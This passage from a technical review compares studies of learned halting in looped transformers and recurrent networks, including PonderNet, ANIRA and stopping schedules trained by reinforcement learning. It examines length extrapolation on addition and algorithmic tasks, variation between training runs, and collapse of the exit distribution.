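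Pictures of LocRNN's state on a 14-segment image suggest that it traces the contour from both disks at once and bases its answer on whether the two traces meet. This method would need more steps for longer contours. Veerabadran and colleagues didn't test this interpretation by altering the state partway through a run.

### Adding numbers of up to 72 digits

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) trains a looped transformer to add two decimal numbers. The model loops a single layer and uses a PonderNet halting unit to stop each token separately. It receives the input only at the first step.

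All the numbers are written backwards, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32+81=14. This makes the task easier for a model that writes one digit at a time, because each carry comes from digits the model has already added. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end of the numbers.

Unlike many other successful addition models, this one gets no extra information about which digits belong in the same column. It also has no positional encodings, which normally mark each token's place in a sequence.

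The researchers trained models on three ranges of length. They then tested them on pairs of numbers with every combination of lengths and looked for the longest length up to which exact-match accuracy stayed above 99%. A pair's length is the length of its longer number.

| Training lengths | Above 99% up to | Ratio | Exact match at that length | Step limit in training | Step limit in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
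| 1–10 digits | 13 digits | 1.3 | 100.0% | 50 | 60 |
| 1–20 digits | 34 digits | 1.7 | 99.7% | 40 | 120 |
| 1–40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 | 99.5% | 55 | 200 |

The last row is a strict standard, since 99.5% exact match on 72 digits would mean about one wrong digit in 14,000 if errors were independent. Beyond these lengths, accuracy fell gradually. Until near the point of failure, the models were almost as accurate on sums with long chains of carries as on other sums, so they had not simply learned to handle short chains.

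The ratio of 1.8 applies only to the model with the longest training range, and it is moderate compared with the ratios for models that receive help aligning digits. Ibrahimli and colleagues list one that extrapolated from 20 digits to 100 using embeddings that mark digit positions, and another that extrapolated from 30 to 200 by giving matching digits the same position label. Those models differ in other ways too, but their results suggest that aligning the digits is a large part of the difficulty.

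This experiment ran the block past its training limit. The stopping step grew roughly in line with the length of the answer. In the plots, it reached about 60 for the model trained with at most 40 steps and more than 120 for the one trained with at most 55. The sums that took this many steps were too long for the models to add reliably, but if the growth is close to linear, a 72-digit sum also took well over 55 steps.

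The models also failed without using all the steps available to them. The model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could take 120 steps in testing, yet its accuracy dropped below 99% beyond 34 digits. Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest that the prior may favour stopping too early, or that the internal computation may drift on long inputs.

### The 40-step control

To test whether halting matters, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained a model that always ran for 40 steps, using numbers of 1 to 20 digits. It learned the task at those lengths but did far worse than the PonderNet models on numbers of 21 to 30 digits. The paper plots the accuracy on these longer numbers but doesn't state the value.

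The control has the same block, data and training limit on steps, and it still failed, so repetition alone was not enough in this setup. A shortage of steps probably didn't cause the failure, because the PonderNet model took roughly one step per digit, and 40 steps should be ample for 30 digits.

However, the control without a halting unit also lacks PonderNet's loss, which scores the answer at every step, weighted by the exit probabilities. Training with PonderNet might produce a better block even if a simple rule chose the step at test time. Popescu and colleagues similarly found that fixed loss weights and a confidence rule beat jointly trained gates on in-range arithmetic.

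It is unclear whether scoring every step helps extrapolation. *PAR* (2026), a paper on tracking a changing state over long sequences, cites one study in which supervising every step gave modest extrapolation, and another in which training models for the final answer at each step made them worse at combining familiar parts in new ways.

Two further controls would separate these effects. One would train with a loss at every step but no halting unit. The other would keep the trained PonderNet block and replace its halting unit with a constant, a confidence rule or a step count computed from the input length. The length-based count is a serious candidate because it was enough for Fan and colleagues' looped models in binary addition. Kuo and colleagues examine more directly how stopping affects training, also in binary addition.

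The small number of runs is another weakness. The PonderNet training curves average three runs per range, but the control is a single run. The accuracy limits in the table come from one trained model per range. One unlucky control run could exaggerate the gap, and Ibrahimli and colleagues acknowledge that they need more control runs.

### Later digits at later steps

Ibrahimli and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs of a step-by-step method. If the model works through the columns in order, then the answer to an early column should become available at an early step, and the answer to a later column at a later step. They took the model's state just before it writes each digit and measured four things at every step:

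- **Position.** They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information a state contains, to recover which digit of the answer comes next. The probes succeeded only around a certain step, and that step was later for later digits.
- **The answer itself.** They applied the model's own output layer to the state. The probability of the correct digit was usually low at first and then rose sharply, again later for later digits.
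- **Change in the state.** Most of the change between successive steps happened around the same point.
- **Halting.** The stopping probability rose after the correct digit had become readable.

The step at which digit $k$ becomes available follows roughly a straight line:

$$\tau(k) \approx \alpha k + \beta_0$$

For example, with a slope $\alpha$ of 1 and an offset $\beta_0$ of 3, digit 10 would become readable at step 13 and digit 20 at step 23. Ibrahimli and colleagues call this moving boundary a computation frontier. The frontier continues beyond the training lengths, as it would with a reusable digit-by-digit method.

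The agreement between the measurements is more convincing than any one of them. A probe can find information that the model never uses, but the output layer is part of the model, and its predictions improved at the same steps.

It is less clear what the extra steps do. When the model writes digit 20, it has already written the previous 19, so it can work out the carry from the previous column alone. If that column contains 7 and 5 and the answer there is 3, the column must have added up to 13, so the next carry is 1. The extra steps may instead go into finding the right column. Without positional encodings, the model probably has to work out how far along it is, and the position probes succeed at about the same steps as the answer appears. The frontier would then reflect counting along the numbers more than arithmetic.

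All of this evidence is observational. Unlike Liang and colleagues, Ibrahimli and colleagues didn't replace parts of the state to see how the answers changed. They acknowledge that without such interventions they can't show that the frontier is necessary for the correct answers.

### ANIRA takes more steps and still fails

Moosa and colleagues found the opposite with ANIRA. One version, ANIRA-E, fixes each token's number of steps in advance, and the other, ANIRA-O, decides after every step whether to stop. Both gave more steps to larger problems, but they answered wrongly on problem sizes not seen in training.

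One test used MANO, a task of evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The models trained on expressions with 3 to 16 operations and could take up to 14 steps. Accuracy was 94.3% on expressions of the trained lengths but dropped sharply on longer ones, of up to about 30 operations. The paper plots the results for the longer expressions but doesn't give exact figures.

This test has the best baselines of the four experiments. It includes a looped model without adaptive stopping, to test whether choosing the number of steps helps, and an ordinary transformer with different weights in each layer, to test whether sharing weights helps. All four models did well at the training lengths and poorly beyond them. ANIRA-O's accuracy fell more slowly, and on the longest expressions it was more accurate than both ANIRA-E and the looped model without adaptive stopping. Its accuracy there was still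 low, so deciding after each step brought only a modest benefit. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, which makes a small advantage hard to interpret.

The step limit weakens the MANO result as a test of extrapolation. The limit stayed at 14 in testing, and at least one version already used close to 14 steps on answers to the longest training expressions, which left little room for more steps on a 30-operation expression. Longer expressions still get more total computation because the models do part of the work while reading the question, but a higher limit might have helped.

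The other test, on CLRS-Text, is harder to dismiss. CLRS-Text is a benchmark of classic algorithms such as sorting, finding shortest paths and matching strings. Moosa and colleagues removed the worked steps that normally accompany each problem, which left 23 distinct tasks. They trained one model of each version on all 23, with a limit of 6 computation steps. The training data covered only some input sizes, with gaps between them.

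The average number of steps generally rose with input size. For sorting, it rose from roughly 2.4 to 3 as lists grew to about 36 items. For string matching, it rose from about 2 to as many as 5 for inputs of up to 64 symbols. But on all the tasks whose results the paper plots, accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from training, even when the missing size lay between two sizes that the model had trained on.

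The step limit doesn't explain those gaps, because a model that can handle a larger list within six steps has enough steps for a smaller one. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate solutions for particular sizes. A stopping rule can't fix that, because it only selects among the answers the block produces.

Both versions scored 100% on BREVO, the graph task. The reported results cover only graphs of 3 to 30 nodes, the range used in training, so they don't test extrapolation.

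### How the four comparisons differ

| Experiment | Main baseline | What the baseline controls for | Missing comparison | More steps than training allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PonderNet on parity | ACT | network, repetition and step limit | same network with a constant number of steps | no |
| LocRNN on contours and mazes | hConvGRU with constant steps or a settling rule | training data and number of parameters | figures for LocRNN without ACT | no on contours, unclear on mazes |
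| Looped transformer on addition | same model with 40 steps and no halting unit | block, data and training step limit | a loss at every step without a halting unit | yes |
| ANIRA on expressions and algorithms | looped model without adaptive stopping, and an ordinary transformer | repetition and weight sharing | a higher step limit in testing | no |

The positive results come from experiments with weaker baselines. The parity experiment compares two learned stopping methods, so it can't show that learned stopping beats a fixed number of steps. The contour and maze experiment changes the network along with the stopping rule. The addition experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of learned stopping, but its control also changes the loss and has only one run. ANIRA has the most informative baselines, and adaptive stopping shows almost no benefit over them.

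Differences between the tasks could also explain why ANIRA failed where the addition model succeeded. Reversed addition repeats the same small operation at every column, while on CLRS-Text one model with a single-layer core has to learn many algorithms from answers alone. ANIRA's code is also adapted from Llama 2, which uses positional encodings, so long expressions may contain positions that were absent from its training data. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failures at sizes between the training sizes, however.

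None of the four experiments reports oracle accuracy on the harder inputs, so it is unclear how many wrong answers come from stopping at a bad step.

### Why rising step counts prove little

All four papers treat longer runs on harder inputs as a sign that adaptive computation is working. This is weak evidence, because a network can learn to detect that an input is large without learning how to solve it. Suppose a network memorises separate methods for sorting lists of 8 and 16 items, and its halting unit responds to the number of items. On a list of 12, it would run for an intermediate number of steps and give a wrong answer. Its step count would still rise with list length, as it would in a network that had learned to sort. ANIRA's results on CLRS-Text look much like this.

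Step counts can also rise with difficulty when the stopping rule isn't learned. *AdaLoop* (2026) adds repeated visual processing to models that answer questions about images, and uses an untrained rule that stops once the answer is stable. All three models tested took more steps on average for harder questions. In one of them, the average rose from 2.11 steps on easy questions to 2.15 on medium ones. Compared with stopping after the first step, the extra steps improved accuracy on the easy questions but slightly reduced it on the medium ones. Harder questions may simply keep the answer changing for longer, whether or not it improves.

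A correct method doesn't need its number of steps to grow at a particular rate either, because that number depends on how much the block computes in each step. PonderNet, for example, takes five steps on parity.

Stronger evidence would come from changing the model's state during the computation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the addition model works through the columns in order, replacing the state that tracks its position with the one from an earlier column should make it write that column's digit. *PAR* also avoids relying on step counts, by defining in advance what each step should compute so that researchers can check the intermediate results directly.

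## Differences between training runs and the effect of random stopping

The decimal-addition experiment has only one control run. This is a serious weakness because two networks with the same design and accuracy on the training lengths can differ widely on longer inputs. Kuo and colleagues measured this variation in looped transformers, with 32 runs per method on binary addition and 18 on each of three other tasks. One of the methods learns when to stop. They also tested whether the variation depends on how many steps the network runs in training.

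### Equal in training, far apart on longer inputs

Runs of the same experiment usually differ in their random initial weights and in the order of the training examples. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, studied both in fixed-depth transformers that add decimal numbers. They trained ten networks on numbers of up to 40 digits, with the same data order but different initial weights. All ten were perfect on the training lengths. The best was nearly perfect on 100-digit numbers, but accuracy at that length varied greatly between runs. They then combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Data order alone also made a large difference, although some initial weights did well with every order.

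Runs can split into two groups, one that extrapolates and one that doesn't, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports for addition and counting. An average accuracy of 50% may then be far from the accuracy of any single run. The two groups remained when a continuous measure of error replaced exact match, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

Kuo and colleagues used Fan and colleagues' looped design, with a three-layer block, input injection and no positional encodings. They trained on lengths below 20 and tested on every fifth length from 20 to 60. For comparison, they trained ordinary transformers with 3 layers, which have the same number of weights as the block, and with 60 layers, which have the same depth as 20 passes through it.

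On addition, the ordinary transformers learned to add numbers of the lengths used in training but quickly failed on longer ones. The best looped networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others with similar training accuracy failed soon after 19 digits. At a given test length, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs averaged 8.7 points for looped networks that always ran 20 steps and 12.2 points for those that ran one step per digit. It was under 1 point for the ordinary transformers, probably because they all failed.

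Giving every run the same initial weights, or the same data order, did not reduce the variation between runs. It stayed at about 9 points with 20 steps and rose to about 16 with one step per digit. Either source of randomness alone is therefore enough to change how a looped network extrapolates. Increasing the fixed number of steps from 10 to 20 improved average accuracy on longer numbers but also made the runs differ more.

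Kuo and colleagues attribute the variation between training runs to the link between a sum's length and its number of steps in training. If a 12-digit sum always gets exactly 12 steps, the block can learn a method that works only when the number of steps equals the number of digits. This can't be the whole explanation, since networks that ran 20 steps for every length also varied a lot between runs.

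### Four ways to choose the number of training steps

Kuo and colleagues compared four schedules, which are rules for choosing the number of steps in training. For an input of length $n$, they are:

- **Always 20 steps.**
- **Length-matched:** $n$ steps, as in Fan and colleagues' work.
- **Random around the length:** $n$ plus a random whole number from −5 to 5, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 20. A 12-digit sum gets between 7 and 17 steps.
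- **Learned:** a halting unit, which they call a stopping head, gives a probability to each number of steps from 1 to 20, and training draws one at random.

All four compute the loss after only one step per example. They differ in which step that is.

At test time, policy accuracy uses 20 steps for the first schedule and $n$ steps for the second and third. The learned schedule uses the step with the highest stopping probability, up to a limit of 30. The search for oracle accuracy covers steps 1 to $n+2$.

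### Training the stopping head by reinforcement learning

After each step $t$, the stopping head averages the network's state over all positions and computes a conditional stopping probability $r_t$. As in PonderNet, these probabilities define an exit distribution $\pi$, with a forced stop at step 20.

Training draws a stopping step $\tau$ from this distribution and computes the loss $\ell_\tau$ of the answer at that step. The reward is $R = -\ell_\tau$, so a smaller error earns a higher reward. The head's weights $\phi$ then move in the direction

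$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \ln \pi(\tau) + \lambda\,\nabla_\phi H(\pi)$$

Here $b$ is a baseline that tracks recent rewards, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the exit distribution, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. After each batch, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the batch's average reward $\bar{R}$:

$$b \leftarrow 0.9\,b + 0.1\,\bar{R}$$

Suppose the baseline is −0.5. If the network stops at step 8 with a loss of 0.2, then $R - b = 0.3$, and the update makes stopping at step 8 more likely for similar inputs by raising $r_8$ and lowering $r_1$ to $r_7$, because the network has to pass those steps to reach step 8. If it stops at step 3 with a loss of 1.1, then $R - b = -0.6$, and the update makes stopping at step 3 less likely. If the average reward in this batch is −0.4, the new baseline is −0.49.

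Without a baseline, every reward would be negative and every update would make the sampled step less likely, even after a good answer. Subtracting $b$ reduces this noise without changing the average update, because the exit probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_t \pi(t)\,\nabla_\phi \ln \pi(t) = \nabla_\phi \sum_t \pi(t) = 0$$

The entropy term keeps the probability spread over several steps, as in Ouro. The method has no ponder cost and is not meant to save computation. It runs all 20 steps on every training batch, and training took about as long as with the other schedules.

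The reward changes only the head's weights, and the block learns only from the loss at the sampled step. The head still influences the block because it determines the steps at which the loss is computed, as the gates did in Popescu and colleagues' experiments.

### Accuracy and spread on four tasks

Dyck-1 inputs have a simple nested structure, like brackets of a single type. In Unique Set, the model must output the distinct symbols in a string in order of first appearance, and in Copy it must repeat the input. The table gives average accuracy over the test lengths. Spread is the standard deviation between runs, after each run's oracle accuracy is averaged over the test lengths.

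| Task | Training schedule | Oracle accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| Addition | length-matched | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Addition | random around the length | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| Addition | learned | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |
| Dyck-1 | always 20 | 84.6 | 51.8 | 23.8 |
| Dyck-1 | length-matched | 66.6 | 34.2 | 33.3 |
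| Dyck-1 | random around the length | 88.2 | 85.4 | 18.7 |
| Dyck-1 | learned | 97.5 | 93.2 | 3.6 |
| Unique Set | always 20 | 66.1 | 24.4 | 34.0 |
| Unique Set | length-matched | 78.5 | 64.5 | 17.5 |
| Unique Set | random around the length | 73.2 | 68.8 | 9.3 |
| Unique Set | learned | 82.8 | 77.5 | 3.3 |
| Copy | always 20 | 62.3 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Copy | length-matched | 68.7 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| Copy | random around the length | 55.9 | 54.4 | 8.5 |
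| Copy | learned | 43.2 | 41.3 | 2.7 |

The learned schedule had the smallest spread on all four tasks and the highest accuracy on three. On addition, with 32 runs per schedule, it led the random schedule by 14 points in oracle accuracy, a difference far too large to be chance. The 9-point lead on Dyck-1 is less certain, at about twice its standard error, because that task had fewer runs and the random schedule's results varied more.

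An average of 45% on addition still means limited extrapolation. With nine test lengths, a network that was always right up to 35 digits and always wrong beyond that would average 44%. With the learned schedule, mean oracle accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 digits, compared with 20 digits for the length-matched schedule and 25 for the other two. On Dyck-1, mean oracle accuracy with the learned schedule stayed above 90% up to length 60, the longest tested.

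Most of the learned schedule's advantage seems to come from a better block. Oracle accuracy, which doesn't depend on where the head stops, was 14 points higher on addition with the learned schedule than with the random one. Stopping at the head's chosen step at test time lowered accuracy by 5.8 points from the oracle's, whereas running $n$ steps with the random schedule lowered it by only 1.3. These gaps are rough measures of bad stopping, because the oracle and the head choose from different ranges of steps. On 60-digit sums, for example, the oracle can pick any step up to 62 and the head only steps up to 30.

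It is less clear that the schedule had to be learned. The learned exit distribution differs from the random schedule in its centre and shape, and Kuo and colleagues didn't test a fixed random schedule that matches it. Their tests with lower step limits during training suggest that the centre matters. The learned schedule's oracle accuracy on addition was 48.7% with a limit of 10 steps, slightly higher than with a limit of 20, but fell to 26.3% with a limit of 5. The block can therefore learn to add numbers of up to 19 digits with fewer than one step per digit, and a random schedule centred on fewer steps might have done better than the one they tried.

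These small models also don't show whether random schedules help language models extrapolate. Wu and colleagues trained their gateless models with random schedules but measured prediction error on ordinary text rather than extrapolation.

### Why random stopping makes runs more alike

In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, randomly varying the number of steps reduced the spread between training runs without a learned head. On addition, varying the number of steps around the problem length reduced the spread from 9.9 to 5.9 points. Varying the number around a constant 20 reduced the spread from 7.4 to 4.7 points and left average accuracy at 34.2%.

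The first is that random step counts average out quirks of particular steps. Write the gradient of the loss at step $k$ as

$$G_k = \bar{G} + \xi_k$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the part that nearby steps share and $\xi_k$ is specific to step $k$. A schedule that always uses the same step for an input keeps following the same $\xi_k$. With a random choice among $m$ steps, the average update follows the average of the $\xi_k$ instead. If each has a length of at most $B$, and the overlap between any two (their inner product) is at most $\rho B^2$, then the squared distance between the average update and $\bar{G}$ is at most

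$$B^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With 11 possible steps, the step-specific part shrinks to at most 30% of $B$ when $\rho = 0$ and at most 74% when $\rho = 0.5$. Averaging therefore helps much less if nearby steps have similar step-specific effects.

The second explanation is that random step counts train the block to give the same answer at nearby steps. It has to answer the same kind of input correctly after 10 steps in one update and after 13 in another, so it can't learn to produce the answer only at one exact step. Kuo and colleagues prove that if a low loss requires the state at each of these steps to be close to one shared target state, then the states must be close to each other. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong, since quite different states can produce the same answer.

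Measurements on addition fit the second explanation. Kuo and colleagues ran trained networks for different numbers of steps and counted how often one more step changed the answer. With the two deterministic schedules, answers kept changing for many steps and were often right only within a narrow range of step counts. With the random schedule, answers settled sooner and stayed right over a wider range.

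A further experiment tested whether the randomness itself matters. Instead of drawing one step from the range $n \pm 5$, training averaged the losses at all the steps in that range. The spread fell to 3.9 points, lower than with random draws, and the gap between oracle and policy accuracy was again about 1.3 points. Training on several nearby steps is therefore enough to make the runs more alike, even without randomness. However, averaging the losses extrapolated slightly worse, with an average oracle accuracy of 27.6% compared with 30.9% for random draws.

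The architecture can also affect how much results vary between training runs. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) reports less variation when a recurrent network can use attention to look back at what it wrote to its memory.

### Consistent runs that extrapolate badly

Neither explanation gives a reason to expect better extrapolation. Training includes only short inputs, so the shared part of the gradient can lead to a method that works only on them. Nearby steps can also agree on a wrong answer. A wider random range of $n \pm 10$ kept the spread on addition well below that of the length-matched schedule, but typical accuracy was lower than with $n \pm 5$.

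The clearest case is Copy, where the learned schedule reduced the standard deviation across training runs from 13.2 points with length-matched training to 2.7, but oracle accuracy fell from 68.7% to 43.2%. A length-matched run would have to be almost two standard deviations below average to do as badly as the average run with the learned schedule. Because oracle accuracy was so low, a better stopping rule could not have made the learned schedule accurate within the tested range of steps.

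The ranking changed when the networks had to use their own stopping rules. The random schedule then did best on Copy, at 54.4%, while the length-matched and learned schedules scored 43.8% and 41.3%. Length-matched networks often produced the right copy at some step, but often not at step $n$.

It is unclear why Copy differs from the other tasks. The way the number of steps grows with length does not seem to explain it. Fan and colleagues' hand-written program for copying moves the string by one place per step, but their program for binary addition also needs about one step per digit, and length-matched training gave the worst results on addition.

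### How exit distributions collapse

Kuo and colleagues also trained a PonderNet-style network on binary addition. Its oracle accuracy was 29.4%, and its spread of 15.1 points was the largest of any method they tried on this task. The exit distribution often collapsed, with nearly all the probability ending up on one step, and the results depended strongly on data order.

Kuo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which any step that happens to gain probability early in training can take over. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar loop in Ouro, where the last step takes up a growing share of the training signal. In *Closing the Loop*, a language model's gate instead learned to stop after the first step, and the later steps stopped receiving a useful training signal.

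Drawing one step at random does not remove this loop. Averaged over the random draws, the gradient that the block receives in Kuo and colleagues' method is

$$\sum_t \pi(t)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t$$

where $\theta$ stands for the block's weights. PonderNet's loss gives each step's error the same weight, and the reward also pushes the head in the same average direction as that loss does. When Kuo and colleagues removed the entropy term, their learned schedule collapsed too. It settled on a small number of steps, and oracle accuracy fell to 12.5%. An entropy weight of 0.1, a hundred times the usual value, avoided this but gave only 31.4%.

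The PonderNet-style network collapsed even with an entropy weight of 0.01, ten times the weight that was enough to prevent collapse in the learned schedule. One possible reason is that the learned schedule's rewards come from single random draws and are therefore noisy. This noise may make the head change its probabilities more slowly, giving the block time to learn to use other steps before the distribution narrows. The stopping loss also can't change the block directly in the learned schedule, whereas it can in the original PonderNet. Kuo and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

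Reinforcement learning does not always prevent collapse either. In a larger model from *Closing the Loop*, it shifted the gate towards earlier exits when the reward could change the exit probabilities.

Several precautions help in language models:

- **A stronger penalty.** In *Closing the Loop*, a gate with a penalty weight of 0.15 recovered from collapse within about 1,000 updates, while one with a weight of 0.05 stayed collapsed until its run ended at update 2,267. But *CHASE* reports that too strong an entropy term over-regularises the gate.
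- **A gradual start.** When the learning rate rose slowly over the first 1,000 updates, the gate with the weight of 0.15 never came close to collapse. The one with 0.05 gave the first step about 90% of the probability for around 500 updates and then recovered.
- **A minimum weight for every step.** Another experiment in *Closing the Loop* mixed 5% of an equally weighted loss into a three-step model's training, so that each step kept at least 1.7% of the weight. Without this, the gate abandoned the middle step, and the loss there rose to about 10, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

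Collapse is easy to miss because the collapsed model's training loss in *Closing the Loop* looked the same as the other models'. Researchers have to monitor the exit distribution to detect it.

### Two addition studies that disagree

PonderNet-style halting did poorly on binary addition in Kuo and colleagues' experiments, but it extrapolated far better than a fixed number of steps in Ibrahimli and colleagues' decimal-addition experiment. The table compares Ibrahimli and colleagues' models trained on up to 20 digits with Kuo and colleagues' PonderNet-style baseline.

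| | Decimal addition | Binary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Digit order | lowest digit first | highest digit first |
| Output | one digit at a time | all digits at once |
| Stopping decision | separate for each token | one for the whole sum |
| Input injection | none | at every step |
| Layers in the block | 1 | 3 |
| Term that spreads the exit distribution | geometric prior with a mean of about four steps | entropy term |
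| Training runs | 3, with accuracy limits from one of them | 32 runs per method on this task |
| Test lengths | every length up to the mid-50s | every fifth length from 20 to 60 |

The studies conflict partly because they score extrapolation differently. Ibrahimli and colleagues' model stayed above 99% up to 34 digits. If it failed completely after that, it would score 33% on Kuo and colleagues' nine test lengths, not much above their PonderNet-style baseline. Its accuracy declined gradually, so the actual score would be higher. Ibrahimli and colleagues' test was also easier in one respect, because most of its 34-digit sums include a shorter number, while both numbers in Kuo and colleagues' test always have the full length.

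Differences in scoring do not fully explain the conflict. Mean oracle accuracy for the PonderNet-style baseline fell below 90% by 25 digits, a length that Ibrahimli and colleagues' model handled almost perfectly. The comparisons with a fixed number of steps also disagree. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, PonderNet-style halting scored slightly lower on average than always running 20 steps.

Digit order is a strong candidate for explaining the remaining difference. Zhou and colleagues tested it in fixed-depth transformers that write one digit at a time, and putting the lowest digit first improved extrapolation with every type of positional encoding they tried. However, the ten runs that differed so much on 100-digit numbers also used this order, so it did not make runs consistent. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also reports considerable differences on reversed addition between five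 runs with the same data but different initial weights. None of these networks had a halting unit.

How the model writes its answer may matter too. A model that writes one digit at a time makes a separate stopping decision for each digit and can see the digits it has already written. In Kuo and colleagues' network, all the digits must be right at the same step, so a collapsed exit distribution probably does more damage. Fan and colleagues ran the closest test. They compared their own networks, which output all digits at once, with looped transformers that write one digit at a time and always run 20 steps. Writing all digits at once worked better on binary addition, but the two kinds of network also ran for different numbers of steps, and all of them wrote the highest digit first, which is the harder order for a model that writes one digit at a time.

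Input injection is unlikely to explain the conflict by itself. When Fan and colleagues removed it from their length-matched networks, extrapolation generally got worse, and clearly so on addition. Injection should therefore have helped Kuo and colleagues' network, but that network extrapolated less well. Fan and colleagues' networks had no halting unit, so their result doesn't rule out an interaction between injection and learned stopping.

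There are too few runs to show how much results on decimal addition vary between them, but the PonderNet successes are unlikely to be luck. Ibrahimli and colleagues trained three networks on each of three length ranges, and all three sets learned to add numbers somewhat longer than those in training. If only half of such runs normally succeeded, the chance of nine successes in nine runs would be about 0.2%.

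Researchers have done some tests of digit order, output method and input injection without a halting unit, but neither addition study varied them with PonderNet. Researchers could test their effects directly by rerunning Kuo and colleagues' PonderNet-style baseline with the lowest digit first, then with one digit at a time, using 32 runs for each version and recording how often the exit distribution collapses.
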